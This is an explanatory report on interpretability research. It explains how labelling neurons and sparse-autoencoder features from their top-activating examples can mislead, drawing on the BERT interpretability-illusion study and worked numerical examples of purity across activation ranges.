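# How top-activating examples mislead people and language models about what a feature represents

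## How a feature is named from its strongest examples

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network, and much of it starts with labelling features. A feature is a component of the network whose response to each input researchers can measure. It may be a single neuron or a direction in the network's internal state (a fixed weighting of many neurons at once). The strength of its response to an input is its activation. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at its top-activating examples, often the 10 to 40 inputs in a large collection with the highest activation, and describing in a few words what they have in common. People then use the label for everything the feature does, including its responses to thousands of inputs that nobody looked at.

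### Neurons, polysemanticity and sparse autoencoders

In a language model, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP layer, one of the two kinds of layer in a transformer. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, called its activation. To rank whole passages, researchers usually use the neuron's highest activation on any token in each passage.

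Many neurons don't seem to stand for a single concept, which makes them harder to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many combinations.

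Bricken and colleagues also give a toy case in which mixing concepts can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Suppose four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each determine a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two contexts.

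Researchers again disagree about how common polysemanticity is. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 on their rubric, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes much of the older evidence to weak tools and flawed early models. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or its negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also reports that short descriptions fit neurons well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, and found a neuron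 adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still fire on unrelated inputs. For example, one of their neurons adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Cammarata also notes that the 90% figure depends on how many of the weaker activations one counts, which matters when features are named from their strongest examples.

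From 2023 on, the most popular answer to polysemanticity was to leave neurons aside and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. Its first half, the encoder, computes the activation of feature *i* as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

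Here **x** is the internal state at one token, the matrix *W*ₑ has one learned row per feature, and the two **b** terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so each feature measures how far the state points in one direction and stays at exactly zero unless the result clears a threshold. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by a fixed output direction and sums the results to recover **x**. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total amount of activation, so most features are zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features this way. The exact zeros make labelling easier because they split a corpus cleanly into inputs that activate the feature and inputs that don't.

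### From a corpus to a label

The procedure is much the same for neurons and SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give a typical version:

1. Run a large corpus through the model (10 million tokens of web text, in their case) and record every activation of every feature.
2. For each feature, pick some examples on which it is active. The usual choice is to sort by activation and keep the top of the list.
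3. Show the examples to a person or to a language model, the explainer. Each is a short window of text, here 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
4. The explainer writes down what the examples share. This short description is the explanation.
5. Give the explanation and some fresh texts to a scorer, usually another language model, which predicts the activations without seeing them. The better the predictions, the higher the explanation's score.

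In step 5, the scorer either estimates how strongly the feature activates on each token (simulation) or judges which texts activate it (detection). According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), researchers now rely mainly on scores like these to judge how interpretable SAE features are. In step 4, the prompt that Paulo and colleagues used asks for a concise description and adds that the explainer need not mention uninformative examples. This helps produce a readable label, but it also lets the explainer leave out whatever doesn't fit.

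Paulo and colleagues spread their 40 examples over weak and strong activations, but plenty of recent work still uses only the strongest examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) ranks the stored examples on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, by maximum activation and keeps up to 12. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses the 16 strongest windows of a large scan in one of its conditions, with no two from the same document. Researchers returning to neurons also use top examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap choose neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output.

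Naming a feature from its strongest examples has practical advantages. People used to inspect neurons by hand, and a list of ten passages with the active words highlighted fits on one screen. When the passages share something, a reader can spot it in seconds. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), which studies image classifiers, argues for examining lower activations but concedes that keeping to the highest ones makes the job manageable by removing a level of complexity.

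In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and people still wrote better ones. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, got an explanation scoring 0.8 or more, and OpenAI took even these scores to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Paulo and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations about as good as a human's, and put the cost of explaining a million features at $200.

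At that price, each feature gets a short prompt. In a July 2024 post on an earlier version of the same pipeline, the research group EleutherAI counted about 960 prompt tokens per explanation, which leaves room for a few dozen short text excerpts at most. There is little reason to show more. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* notes that with Delphi, the code library of Paulo and colleagues, scores stay flat from 10 examples to 60.

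The top examples often cover only a small share of the inputs that activate a feature. Most features in the study by Paulo and colleagues were active on less than 0.1% of the data. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens is active 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 million, so 40 examples with one activating token each cover 0.4% of its active inputs, and 10 examples cover 0.1%. The share is larger for rarer features, and for one that is active 200 times, 40 examples cover a fifth of the total. A larger corpus reduces the share. With 100 million tokens, 40 examples cover 0.04% of the first feature's active inputs, and they are more extreme than the top 40 from the smaller corpus.

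### Two ways to slice the activation range

A feature's activation range runs from just above zero to its highest recorded value. To look at more than the top of this range, one has to divide the active inputs into groups, and the result depends heavily on how one divides them. An activation quantile groups inputs by rank and holds a fixed share of them, so each decile holds a tenth of the active inputs. An activation interval instead covers a fixed width of activation values, and the number of inputs in it can vary.

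Suppose a feature is active on twelve inputs, with activations 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8, 3.1, 5.6 and 8.0. Four slices of each kind look like this:

| Slice | Quantiles (three inputs each) | Intervals (width 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Third | 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Highest | 3.1, 5.6, 8.0 | 8.0 |

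If we draw one example from each slice, one of the four comes from the three strongest inputs when the slices are quantiles, but three of the four do when the slices are intervals, although those inputs are only a quarter of the total. Both procedures sample "the whole range", but a reader of the interval examples would mostly see strong activations.

Researchers use both equal-width intervals and quantiles. Bricken and colleagues divided the range into 11 evenly spaced intervals, while Paulo and colleagues tested their explanations on deciles. Papers sometimes confuse the two terms. Paulo and colleagues say they follow *Towards Monosemanticity* in sampling from different quantiles, but that paper describes intervals. Intervals can also contain very few examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* draws five test examples from each of four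 equal-width bands, and fills gaps with further top-activating windows when a band holds too few. Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common today because they are easier to think about, and is wary of forcing any one standard on all neurons.

### What it means for an explanation to be right

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reads an explanation as a strong claim: the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that fit the description. The claim can fail on the "all" or on the "only", and each failure has its own measure. Let *A* be the set of inputs that activate the feature and *E* the set of inputs that the explanation covers. Then

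$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers. Precision is the share of covered inputs that do activate the feature.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus contains "stop" 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't" and 40 after "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" would have 100% recall but 10% precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" would have 100% precision but 60% recall. If the activations after "don't" are stronger than those after "won't", the top 40 examples will all contain "don't", and even a careful explainer will write the narrower explanation, because none of those examples show the feature activating after "won't".

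Papers also call these quantities specificity and sensitivity, but they use the words in conflicting ways. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues apply them to the *feature*. A feature is specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on (the explanation's recall), and sensitive if the feature is usually on when the context is present (the explanation's precision). Paulo and colleagues apply them to the *explanation*. Their sensitivity is the share of activating examples that the explanation catches, so it is recall, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity. Their specificity measures how well the explanation rules out non-activating examples. It isn't the same number as precision, but both penalize explanations that are too broad. From here on, this report translates both usages into precision and recall of the explanation.

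A label's recall can differ a great deal across a feature's activation range. Bricken and colleagues measured this for an SAE feature they explain as Arabic script, which they could check automatically from the characters. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, but the share is 98% where the activation is above 5 and 25% where the feature is barely active. Someone who read only the strongest examples would have no reason to doubt the label, which fits most of the tokens that activate the feature but not most of those that activate it weakly.

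Other features seem to cover a broader topic at lower activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, such as a passage on building atomic bombs, and whose weaker ones relate to international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. The label "nuclear weapons" fits the strongest examples but is too narrow for the whole feature. In a polysemantic neuron, the weaker activations may have nothing to do with the strongest ones. A 2021 study of the language model BERT coined the term "interpretability illusion" for this kind of case.

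An explainer writes its explanation to fit the top examples, so the explanation will almost certainly fit them well. That is weak evidence about how well it fits the other 99% or more of the active inputs. It is unclear when a description that is true of the top examples fails for the rest, and whether anyone would notice.

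## The BERT neuron study and what it showed

The term "interpretability illusion" comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers labelled features in the usual way, from the ten sentences with the highest activation, but separately on four collections of text. The same feature often got a different label on each. The study didn't directly test whether a feature's weaker activations contradict its strongest ones, though its results are relevant and later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that they do.

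### Neuron 221

BERT turns a sentence into a list of vectors, one per token, and updates them layer by layer. Every input starts with a special token that stands for no word, and people commonly use its vector to summarize the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this vector from the final layer as the sentence's embedding. They call each of its 768 coordinates a neuron, but these are coordinates of the layer's output, not MLP neurons.

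If **h**(*x*) is the embedding of sentence *x*, and **v** is a direction of length 1, the activation of that direction is

$$a_{\mathbf{v}}(x) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)$$

A neuron is the special case in which **v** picks out a single coordinate. A BERT coordinate has no threshold, so practically every sentence has some positive or negative activation. Unlike an SAE feature, the coordinate only ranks the sentences.

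The study's main example is neuron 221. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activate it most have song titles in common. On text from a question-answering dataset that draws on Wikipedia, the top sentences describe historical events with dates, and on novels they share a third pattern. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions or only the Wikipedia text would have had a tidy label and no reason to doubt it.

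"Song titles" is the wrong label for neuron 221, but the study can't rule out that the neuron stands for a single concept more abstract than any of these labels. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) discuss the same possibility in *Softmax Linear Units* for a vision neuron that responds to cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars. They can't rule out that these have some deep commonality, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together.

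### Random directions look as meaningful as neurons

The full study covered 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, the question-answering text, Wikipedia and the novels. The corpora averaged about 156,000 sentences each, so a top ten is roughly one sentence in every 15,600. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and wrote down any pattern they saw, meaning a single property the sentences shared, such as similar wording or length.

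Some sets held the top ten for a neuron. Others held the top ten for a random direction, a mix of all 768 coordinates with random weights. A third group held ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged the sets without knowing which ones were random. Counting only the cases where both of them found a pattern, the results were:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Share | 95% interval |
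|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten of a neuron | 20 of 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Top ten of a random direction | 27 of 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts using the standard Wilson formula. They are wide, but small samples can't explain the large gap between random sentences and the other two rows. The counts show no difference between neurons and random directions, though a moderate difference could go undetected in samples this small.

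Annotators also found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora, so neuron 221 is not an isolated case. The average would be close to 1 if each neuron represented a single concept that appeared in every corpus.

I think the random directions are the most important control in the study. Nobody trained them to mean anything, yet annotators labelled them as readily as they labelled neurons. Without this control, readers would naturally take the first row to mean that 80% of BERT's neurons have learned a concept, though one that varies with the corpus. Patterns were almost six times as common in the top ten sentences for neurons as in random sets of sentences, so finding one is good evidence that the sentences are not a random draw. But it is no evidence that the neuron is a more natural unit than any other direction in the same space.

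Elhage and colleagues give a reason for caution in extending the BERT result to other kinds of feature. When only linear operations surround a representation, one can rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and leave the network's output unchanged. The original coordinates are then not special, so we should expect them to look like random directions. The embeddings in the BERT study nearly fit this case, but BERT's normalisation step rescales each coordinate separately. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input alone, which does make its axis special. So the 80% and 82% figures don't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions, and they don't conflict with Cammarata's more favourable estimate for MLP neurons in Qwen3-32B. Other kinds of feature still need the same control, and researchers have since run random baselines on SAEs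 too.

### Where the different labels come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three sources for the illusion: differences between corpora, the tendency of similar sentences to lie close together in BERT's embedding space, and mistakes by annotators.

To examine the differences between corpora, they trained a linear classifier to tell from a sentence's embedding which corpus it came from. It could separate them, which means that the corpora occupy different regions of the space. Quora questions are short and interrogative, while sentences from novels are full of dialogue and narration, so this isn't surprising. It has a consequence for labelling, however. Let **μ**_c be the average embedding of corpus *c*. The activation of a sentence from that corpus then splits into two parts:

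$$a_{\mathbf{v}}(x) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_c + \mathbf{v}\cdot\big(\mathbf{h}(x)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\big)$$

The left-hand part is the same for every sentence in the corpus, so only the right-hand part affects which sentences reach the top ten. A label based on Quora questions therefore describes how the highest-ranking questions differ from the average Quora question. Sentences in novels may not vary along the same direction in the same way, and many of the things that distinguish one Quora question from another rarely occur in novels.

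The closeness of similar sentences explains why even a random direction yields a coherent top ten. A high activation in common does very little by itself to make sentences alike. If the embeddings varied equally in all 768 dimensions, holding one of them fixed would reduce the average squared distance between two sentences by 1/768, or 0.13%. Ten sentences with that much in common would look random to a reader. But BERT places sentences with similar wording and subject matter near each other, and neighbours have similar activations on *every* direction, because

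$$|a_{\mathbf{v}}(x)-a_{\mathbf{v}}(y)| \le \lVert \mathbf{h}(x)-\mathbf{h}(y)\rVert$$

Suppose twenty questions about song lyrics form a tight cluster. If a direction happens to point towards it and one of the questions reaches the top ten, several of the others will probably be there too. The annotator sees a clear and real theme, but it belongs to the cluster, and the direction may have no connection with songs anywhere else in the space. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this clustering with a "locality score".

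These two explanations suggest three kinds of concept. A *global* concept fits a direction across the whole space, whatever the corpus. A *dataset-level* concept fits it throughout one corpus but not in others. A *local* concept fits only a small neighbourhood, such as the cluster of song questions. Readers can't distinguish these from a single corpus's top-ten list, since all three produce ten sentences with something in common. Comparing several corpora can expose a label that isn't global, but separating dataset-level concepts from local ones requires looking at the rest of the activation range.

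Annotators' mistakes contribute less. People see patterns in noise, and both annotators saw one in 14% of the random sets. If spurious agreement arose at that rate in every set, about 77% of the neurons would still have a real pattern in their top ten. The annotators varied in how much they read into a set, and the number of patterns per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6. However, the random sets only measure how often people find a theme where there is none, not how often they describe a real theme too narrowly or pick the less important of two.

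### Outliers and the rest of the range

A few odd sentences might have produced the whole effect. In the Quora corpus, 1% of the sentences supplied 48% of the top activations, so each was about 90 times as likely as an ordinary question to appear in a top-ten list.

This concentration can arise even if the sentences are only somewhat unusual. In an idealised 768-dimensional space, a sentence's activations over random directions follow a bell curve whose width is proportional to the sentence's distance from the centre. To reach the top ten in a corpus this size, an ordinary sentence needs an activation about four standard deviations above the mean, which happens for roughly one direction in 30,000. A sentence one and a half times as far from the centre reaches the same activation at only 2.7 of its own standard deviations, which happens for about one direction in 260.

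The illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers, so the outliers can't be its main cause. They still matter to anyone who reads top-ten lists, because nearly half of the examples in the Quora lists come from a small, unusual part of the corpus.

To look beyond the top-activating sentences, Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences by activation, divided them into quintiles (equal fifths) and examined how often particular words occurred in each. If a direction matched its label only in a small cluster at the top, the frequency of related words should be roughly flat across the lower quintiles. For some directions the frequencies changed over the whole range, so these directions carry meaning well below their strongest examples.

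This is the part of the study people most often leave out, and it counts against the bleakest reading of the rest, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. A word unrelated to a direction has about a 1 in 120 chance of rising in frequency through all five quintiles. In a vocabulary of 12,000 words, that would happen to around 100 words per direction, so the size of the rise matters more than its regularity. A trend in word frequency within a corpus can also establish at most a dataset-level concept, and it doesn't show that an annotator's label for the top ten describes the trend correctly.

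### When one corpus's top is another's middle

The contradiction the annotators found is between the top-activating sentences in one corpus and those in another. They didn't label sentences from the middle of the activation range, so the study doesn't show whether "song titles" is a good description of neuron 221's moderate activations on Quora.

The constant **v**·**μ**_c shifts the activations of all sentences in a corpus by the same amount, so it doesn't affect rankings within that corpus, but it does affect the ranking when corpora are pooled. In 62% of comparisons in the BERT study, every sentence in one corpus's top ten had a higher activation than every sentence in the other's. The two top tens overlapped in activation range in the remaining 38%.

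If we merge the two corpora in one of those pairs, the new top ten sentences all come from the corpus with the higher activations, and so does the label. The other corpus's strongest sentences, which have a different theme, are further down the list. The apparent disagreement between two corpora is now a difference between the strongest and weaker activations in the merged corpus.

How much further down depends on the gap between the corpora's average activations. Suppose each corpus has 156,000 sentences, and their activations follow bell curves of equal width but with different averages. The table shows how many sentences in the corpus with the higher average would have stronger activations than the tenth-strongest sentence in the other.

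| Gap between the averages (standard deviations) | Sentences in the higher corpus with a stronger activation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 70 |
| 1 | about 360 |
| 2 | about 5,200 |
| 4 | about 89,000 |

If two corpora's averages differed by little more than half a standard deviation, their top tens would usually not overlap. The 62% could therefore come from modest shifts that leave the lower corpus's top sentences among the strongest few hundred in the pool. Those sentences would mostly be missing from a list of 40 examples, but they would still be in the top decile. One corpus's top sentences would fall in the middle of the other's only if the averages were about four standard deviations apart. That can happen when two kinds of text differ enough, but we can't tell how often from the overlap figure alone.

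Researchers now commonly pool corpora in a loose sense, since the web corpora they use mix many kinds of text. Some pipelines do it deliberately. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that looks for several meanings in each neuron, gathers high-activation examples from a million chatbot conversations and from a large web corpus. Whether this helps depends on the order of the steps. The explainer gets examples of both themes if the strongest examples are taken from each corpus before they are combined. If the corpora are combined first, the one with higher activations can fill the list of top examples, leaving few or none from the other.

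Top-activating examples are only the strongest among the inputs searched, however large the pool. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for the strongest possible input to each of 924 BERT neurons by adjusting an artificial word vector until the activation stopped rising. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, against 1.3 for the best real word in BERT's vocabulary. They conclude that a neuron's most activating word can't be trusted as a description of what it encodes. I would put less weight on the thirtyfold gap, because the artificial vectors lie far from all real words and may reveal little about how BERT handles actual text, and because the comparison used single words, not sentences. But the gap does illustrate that much stronger inputs can exist outside the set searched.

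### What later papers made of it

Several papers report the study accurately. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes neurons that look interpretable on one dataset but seem to do something quite different on another, and recommends confirming explanations on more than one dataset. *N2G* (2023), which presents a method for modelling neurons automatically, also draws the lesson that varied datasets should be used.

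Other papers stretch the study's findings. The neurons it examined were coordinates of BERT's final output, but Elhage and colleagues cite it as a warning about MLP neurons, and *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) includes it in a survey of feed-forward (MLP) layers. Baeumel and colleagues write that the study found none of the dataset concepts to reflect what a neuron knows, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because the quintile test found some directions meaningful over their whole range.

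The BERT study is most often overstated as evidence about how a neuron's top-activating examples differ from the rest of its activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the danger of interpreting a neuron from its maximum activating examples alone, and doesn't mention the comparison between corpora. This goes beyond what the BERT study showed, but the paper's own results support the point. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in Pythia, a family of open language models, that respond to compound terms such as "prime factors" but not to either word in other pairs. Many neurons seemed to be almost perfect detectors, but on a much wider range of text they activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

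One of these neurons, in the smallest Pythia model, also shows how unstable a top list can be. Gurnee and colleagues first examined it on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. When they ran it on 10 billion tokens from the Pile's training portion, 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Both samples came from the Pile, so here a larger sample of the same kind of text was probably enough to change the label. A reader of the new list would have concluded that the neuron detects a fragment of German and missed nearly everything else it responds to.

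Nobody seems to have repeated the full BERT design on a newer model. The closest is a partial check by Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are MLP neurons whose output strongly promotes one token, such as "only" or "number". For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts that activated it most, out of 10,000 from the Pile, and counted how many of the Pile's component datasets those prompts came from. Each of the 50 sets of prompts they counted came from at least two datasets, and the average was just over four.

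Neo and colleagues argue that their neurons may therefore not be subject to the illusion. The argument is reasonable for this kind of neuron, since a neuron that promotes the token "only" has the same function in any corpus. But a top list that mixes datasets doesn't show that the corpora agree. Repeating the BERT test would require making a separate top list for each dataset and checking whether the lists share a pattern. The count also lacks a baseline for how many datasets 20 random prompts would come from. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts, and that they didn't study activations below the top.

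The evidence that the corpus matters for SAE features is only indirect. Van der Ben and colleagues found in 2026 that a feature's explanation score can change a lot from one corpus to another, even between two collections of general web text. But a score can change without the label being wrong, and they did not compare what the feature's top examples have in common on each corpus. It seems that no one has given annotators top lists from several corpora for SAE features alongside lists for random directions and random sentences. Such a study would be far cheaper now than in 2021 because language models can write explanations about as well as people do.

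## Why the strongest examples look purer than the rest

The BERT study found different labels for the same feature on different corpora. A label can mislead just as badly within a single corpus, even if the person reading the examples makes no mistake. This happens whenever a feature activates strongly on a rare kind of input and weakly on a common one. The strongest examples are then purer than the rest, meaning a larger share of them fit the label.

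### An invented population

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 texts contains 1,000 texts of kind A and 20,000 of kind B. Suppose also that a feature's activations follow a bell curve with mean 6 on the A texts and mean 2 on the B texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and that its activation is zero on all other texts. If "active" means above 1, the feature is active on practically all the A texts and 84% of the B texts.

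| Activation | A texts | B texts | Share that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 6,827 | under 0.001% |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 6,827 | 0.02% |
| 3 to 4 | 21 | 2,718 | 0.8% |
| 4 to 5 | 136 | 428 | 24% |
| 5 to 6 | 341 | 26 | 93% |
| Above 6 | 500 | 1 | 99.9% |
| All active texts | 1,000 | 16,827 | 5.6% |

The 20 strongest texts have activations above about 8, which is six standard deviations above the B average. The chance that any of them is a B text is less than 1 in 10,000. Anyone who reads these 20 texts will label the feature "kind A", and the label will be wrong for 94% of the texts that activate the feature. As a predictor of activation, the label therefore has a recall of 5.6%, although its precision is nearly perfect because almost every A text activates the feature. A longer list doesn't help much. The 500 strongest texts contain fewer than one B text on average, and the 1,000 strongest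 contain about 85.

The change from B to A is abrupt because the odds grow exponentially with activation. Write *n* for the number of texts of each kind, *μ* for their average activations and *σ* for the shared standard deviation. At activation *x*, the odds that a text is A and not B are

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2}\right)\right) = \frac{1}{20}\,e^{4(x-4)}$$

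Each additional unit of activation multiplies the odds that a text is A rather than B by e⁴, or about 55. A and B texts are equally common at an activation of 4.75. If the corpus grew to include ten times as many B texts, that point would rise only to 5.3 and the top 20 would still almost certainly be all A, but the label's recall would fall to 0.6%. So the number of B texts has almost no effect on the top list, although it largely determines what the feature usually responds to.

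The strength of the B activations matters much more. If their mean were 4, the top 20 would contain an average of about 0.5 B texts, and if it were 5, nearly half of the top 20 would be B texts. The spread matters too. If the mean stayed at 2 but the standard deviation were 2, about 13 of the top 20 would be B texts. Purity at the top therefore depends on one kind of input activating the feature clearly more strongly than the others, and on the others rarely reaching extreme values.

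### What fills the middle of the range

Real networks can produce this pattern for several reasons, which lead to different expectations about the weaker activations.

The simplest explanation is that a direction mixes several concepts with unequal weights. A neuron computes a weighted sum, so it can add 6 when one concept is present and 2 when another is. The middle of the range should then contain a second recognisable theme, as in the invented population. Whether a reader sees that theme depends on the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) observes that the concept in a feature's description depends largely on which of the feature's groups of activations supplies the top examples. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts mixed in one unit of an image model, starts from the image regions that activate the unit most strongly and relies on several concepts appearing among them. That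 is reasonable when the concepts have similar strengths. With the invented feature, it would need many hundreds of top examples to find enough B texts.

A feature can also point in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose the network represents a concept along one direction, and an SAE learns a direction at an angle *θ* to it. If *c* is the strength of the concept and *u* is the strength of whatever lies along the perpendicular part of the learned direction, the activation before any threshold is

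$$a = c\cos\theta + u\sin\theta$$

At an angle of 10°, the feature loses only 1.5% of its response to the right concept but picks up 17% of the perpendicular one. Its top examples would look almost the same as those of a perfectly aligned feature. At about 18°, the response to the wrong concept is a third as strong as the response to the right one, which is the ratio between B and A above. The middle of the range could contain one theme or several, depending on what lies in the perpendicular direction. If the angle is the problem, a better-trained SAE should reduce it.

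Superposition can cause interference even when a feature's direction exactly matches its concept. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active concept slightly raises or lowers the activations of others. In 512 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√512, or 0.044. If twenty other concepts are active at full strength, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical total is √(20/512), or about 0.2 of full strength.

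This interference contaminates the middle of the activation range but rarely the top. In the random model, it reaches half of full strength on about 1 input in 175, which is almost six times as often as a concept present in 1 input in 1,000 occurs. It reaches full strength on only about 1 input in 5 million. We should therefore expect weak activations on unrelated inputs, which quickly become rarer as activation rises. Real networks don't choose directions at random, and an SAE's threshold removes much of the weakest interference, so these numbers illustrate only the shape of the effect, not its size.

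The remaining possibility is that the feature tracks one thing by degrees, and its extreme cases look unlike its ordinary ones. For example, a feature might measure how unhappy a customer review is. Its top examples might all be furious rants in capital letters, so a reader could label it "shouting". Mild complaints at lower activations would then look like errors, but the feature is consistent and the label is too narrow. In this case, examples at neighbouring activation levels should resemble each other, and no level should mix two separate kinds of text.

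*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows an image feature that may be of this sort. At low activations, the images contain green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no visible ball. As the activation rises, a tennis ball comes to dominate the image, and at high activations it is always present while the background varies. Someone who saw only the high-activation images would naturally label the feature "tennis ball", which describes the low-activation images poorly. This is a single case, and the images came from a generator steered towards each activation level, so they don't show how often real photographs follow the same progression.

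Researchers disagree about which of these causes is most common. Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition, and attributes most of the apparent mixing that remains to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", in which those two letters never occur side by side. On this view, weak activations should be related to the strong ones, though the steps connecting them aren't always obvious. In the essay's examples, a neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. These are selected examples in an informal essay, which doesn't count how many weak activations are related in this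 way, but random interference is a poor explanation for them because it wouldn't favour related concepts.

### The Arabic-script feature

The best-known measurement of purity across the activation range comes from Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of an SAE feature for Arabic script. They chose this feature partly because a computer can recognise Arabic script, which has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. They could therefore score every token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. They then split the feature's activations by that score.

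The feature's purity rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at those above 5, and is 81% overall. The pattern is the same as in the invented population but much milder, because the label fits most of the feature's active tokens rather than a twentieth of them.

The 25% figure is about 190 times Arabic script's share of the training tokens, which is only 0.13%. Even a very weak activation is therefore strong evidence that a token is Arabic. Most tokens at that level are still not Arabic because other tokens outnumber Arabic ones by almost 770 to 1 in the corpus. Even if the feature were active on every Arabic token, the remaining 19% of its activations would amount to about 0.03% of the corpus, or one non-Arabic token in 3,300. When a feature detects something rare enough, even such infrequent errors can make up most of its weak activations.

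The cause of those errors is less clear. Bricken and colleagues also had a rater check other features at different activation levels, and found that higher activations fit the proposed explanations better than lower ones. They suggest that a slight angle between a learned feature and the ideal one could produce this pattern. One of their comparisons gives the idea some support. They trained a second copy of the language model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and found a matching Arabic-script feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first feature's. The second feature was purer at activations between 0 and 1, so the text and the concept alone don't determine the impurity. But both the language model and the SAE had changed, so we can't tell whether the first feature was at an angle to the ideal one or the first model represented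 Arabic less cleanly.

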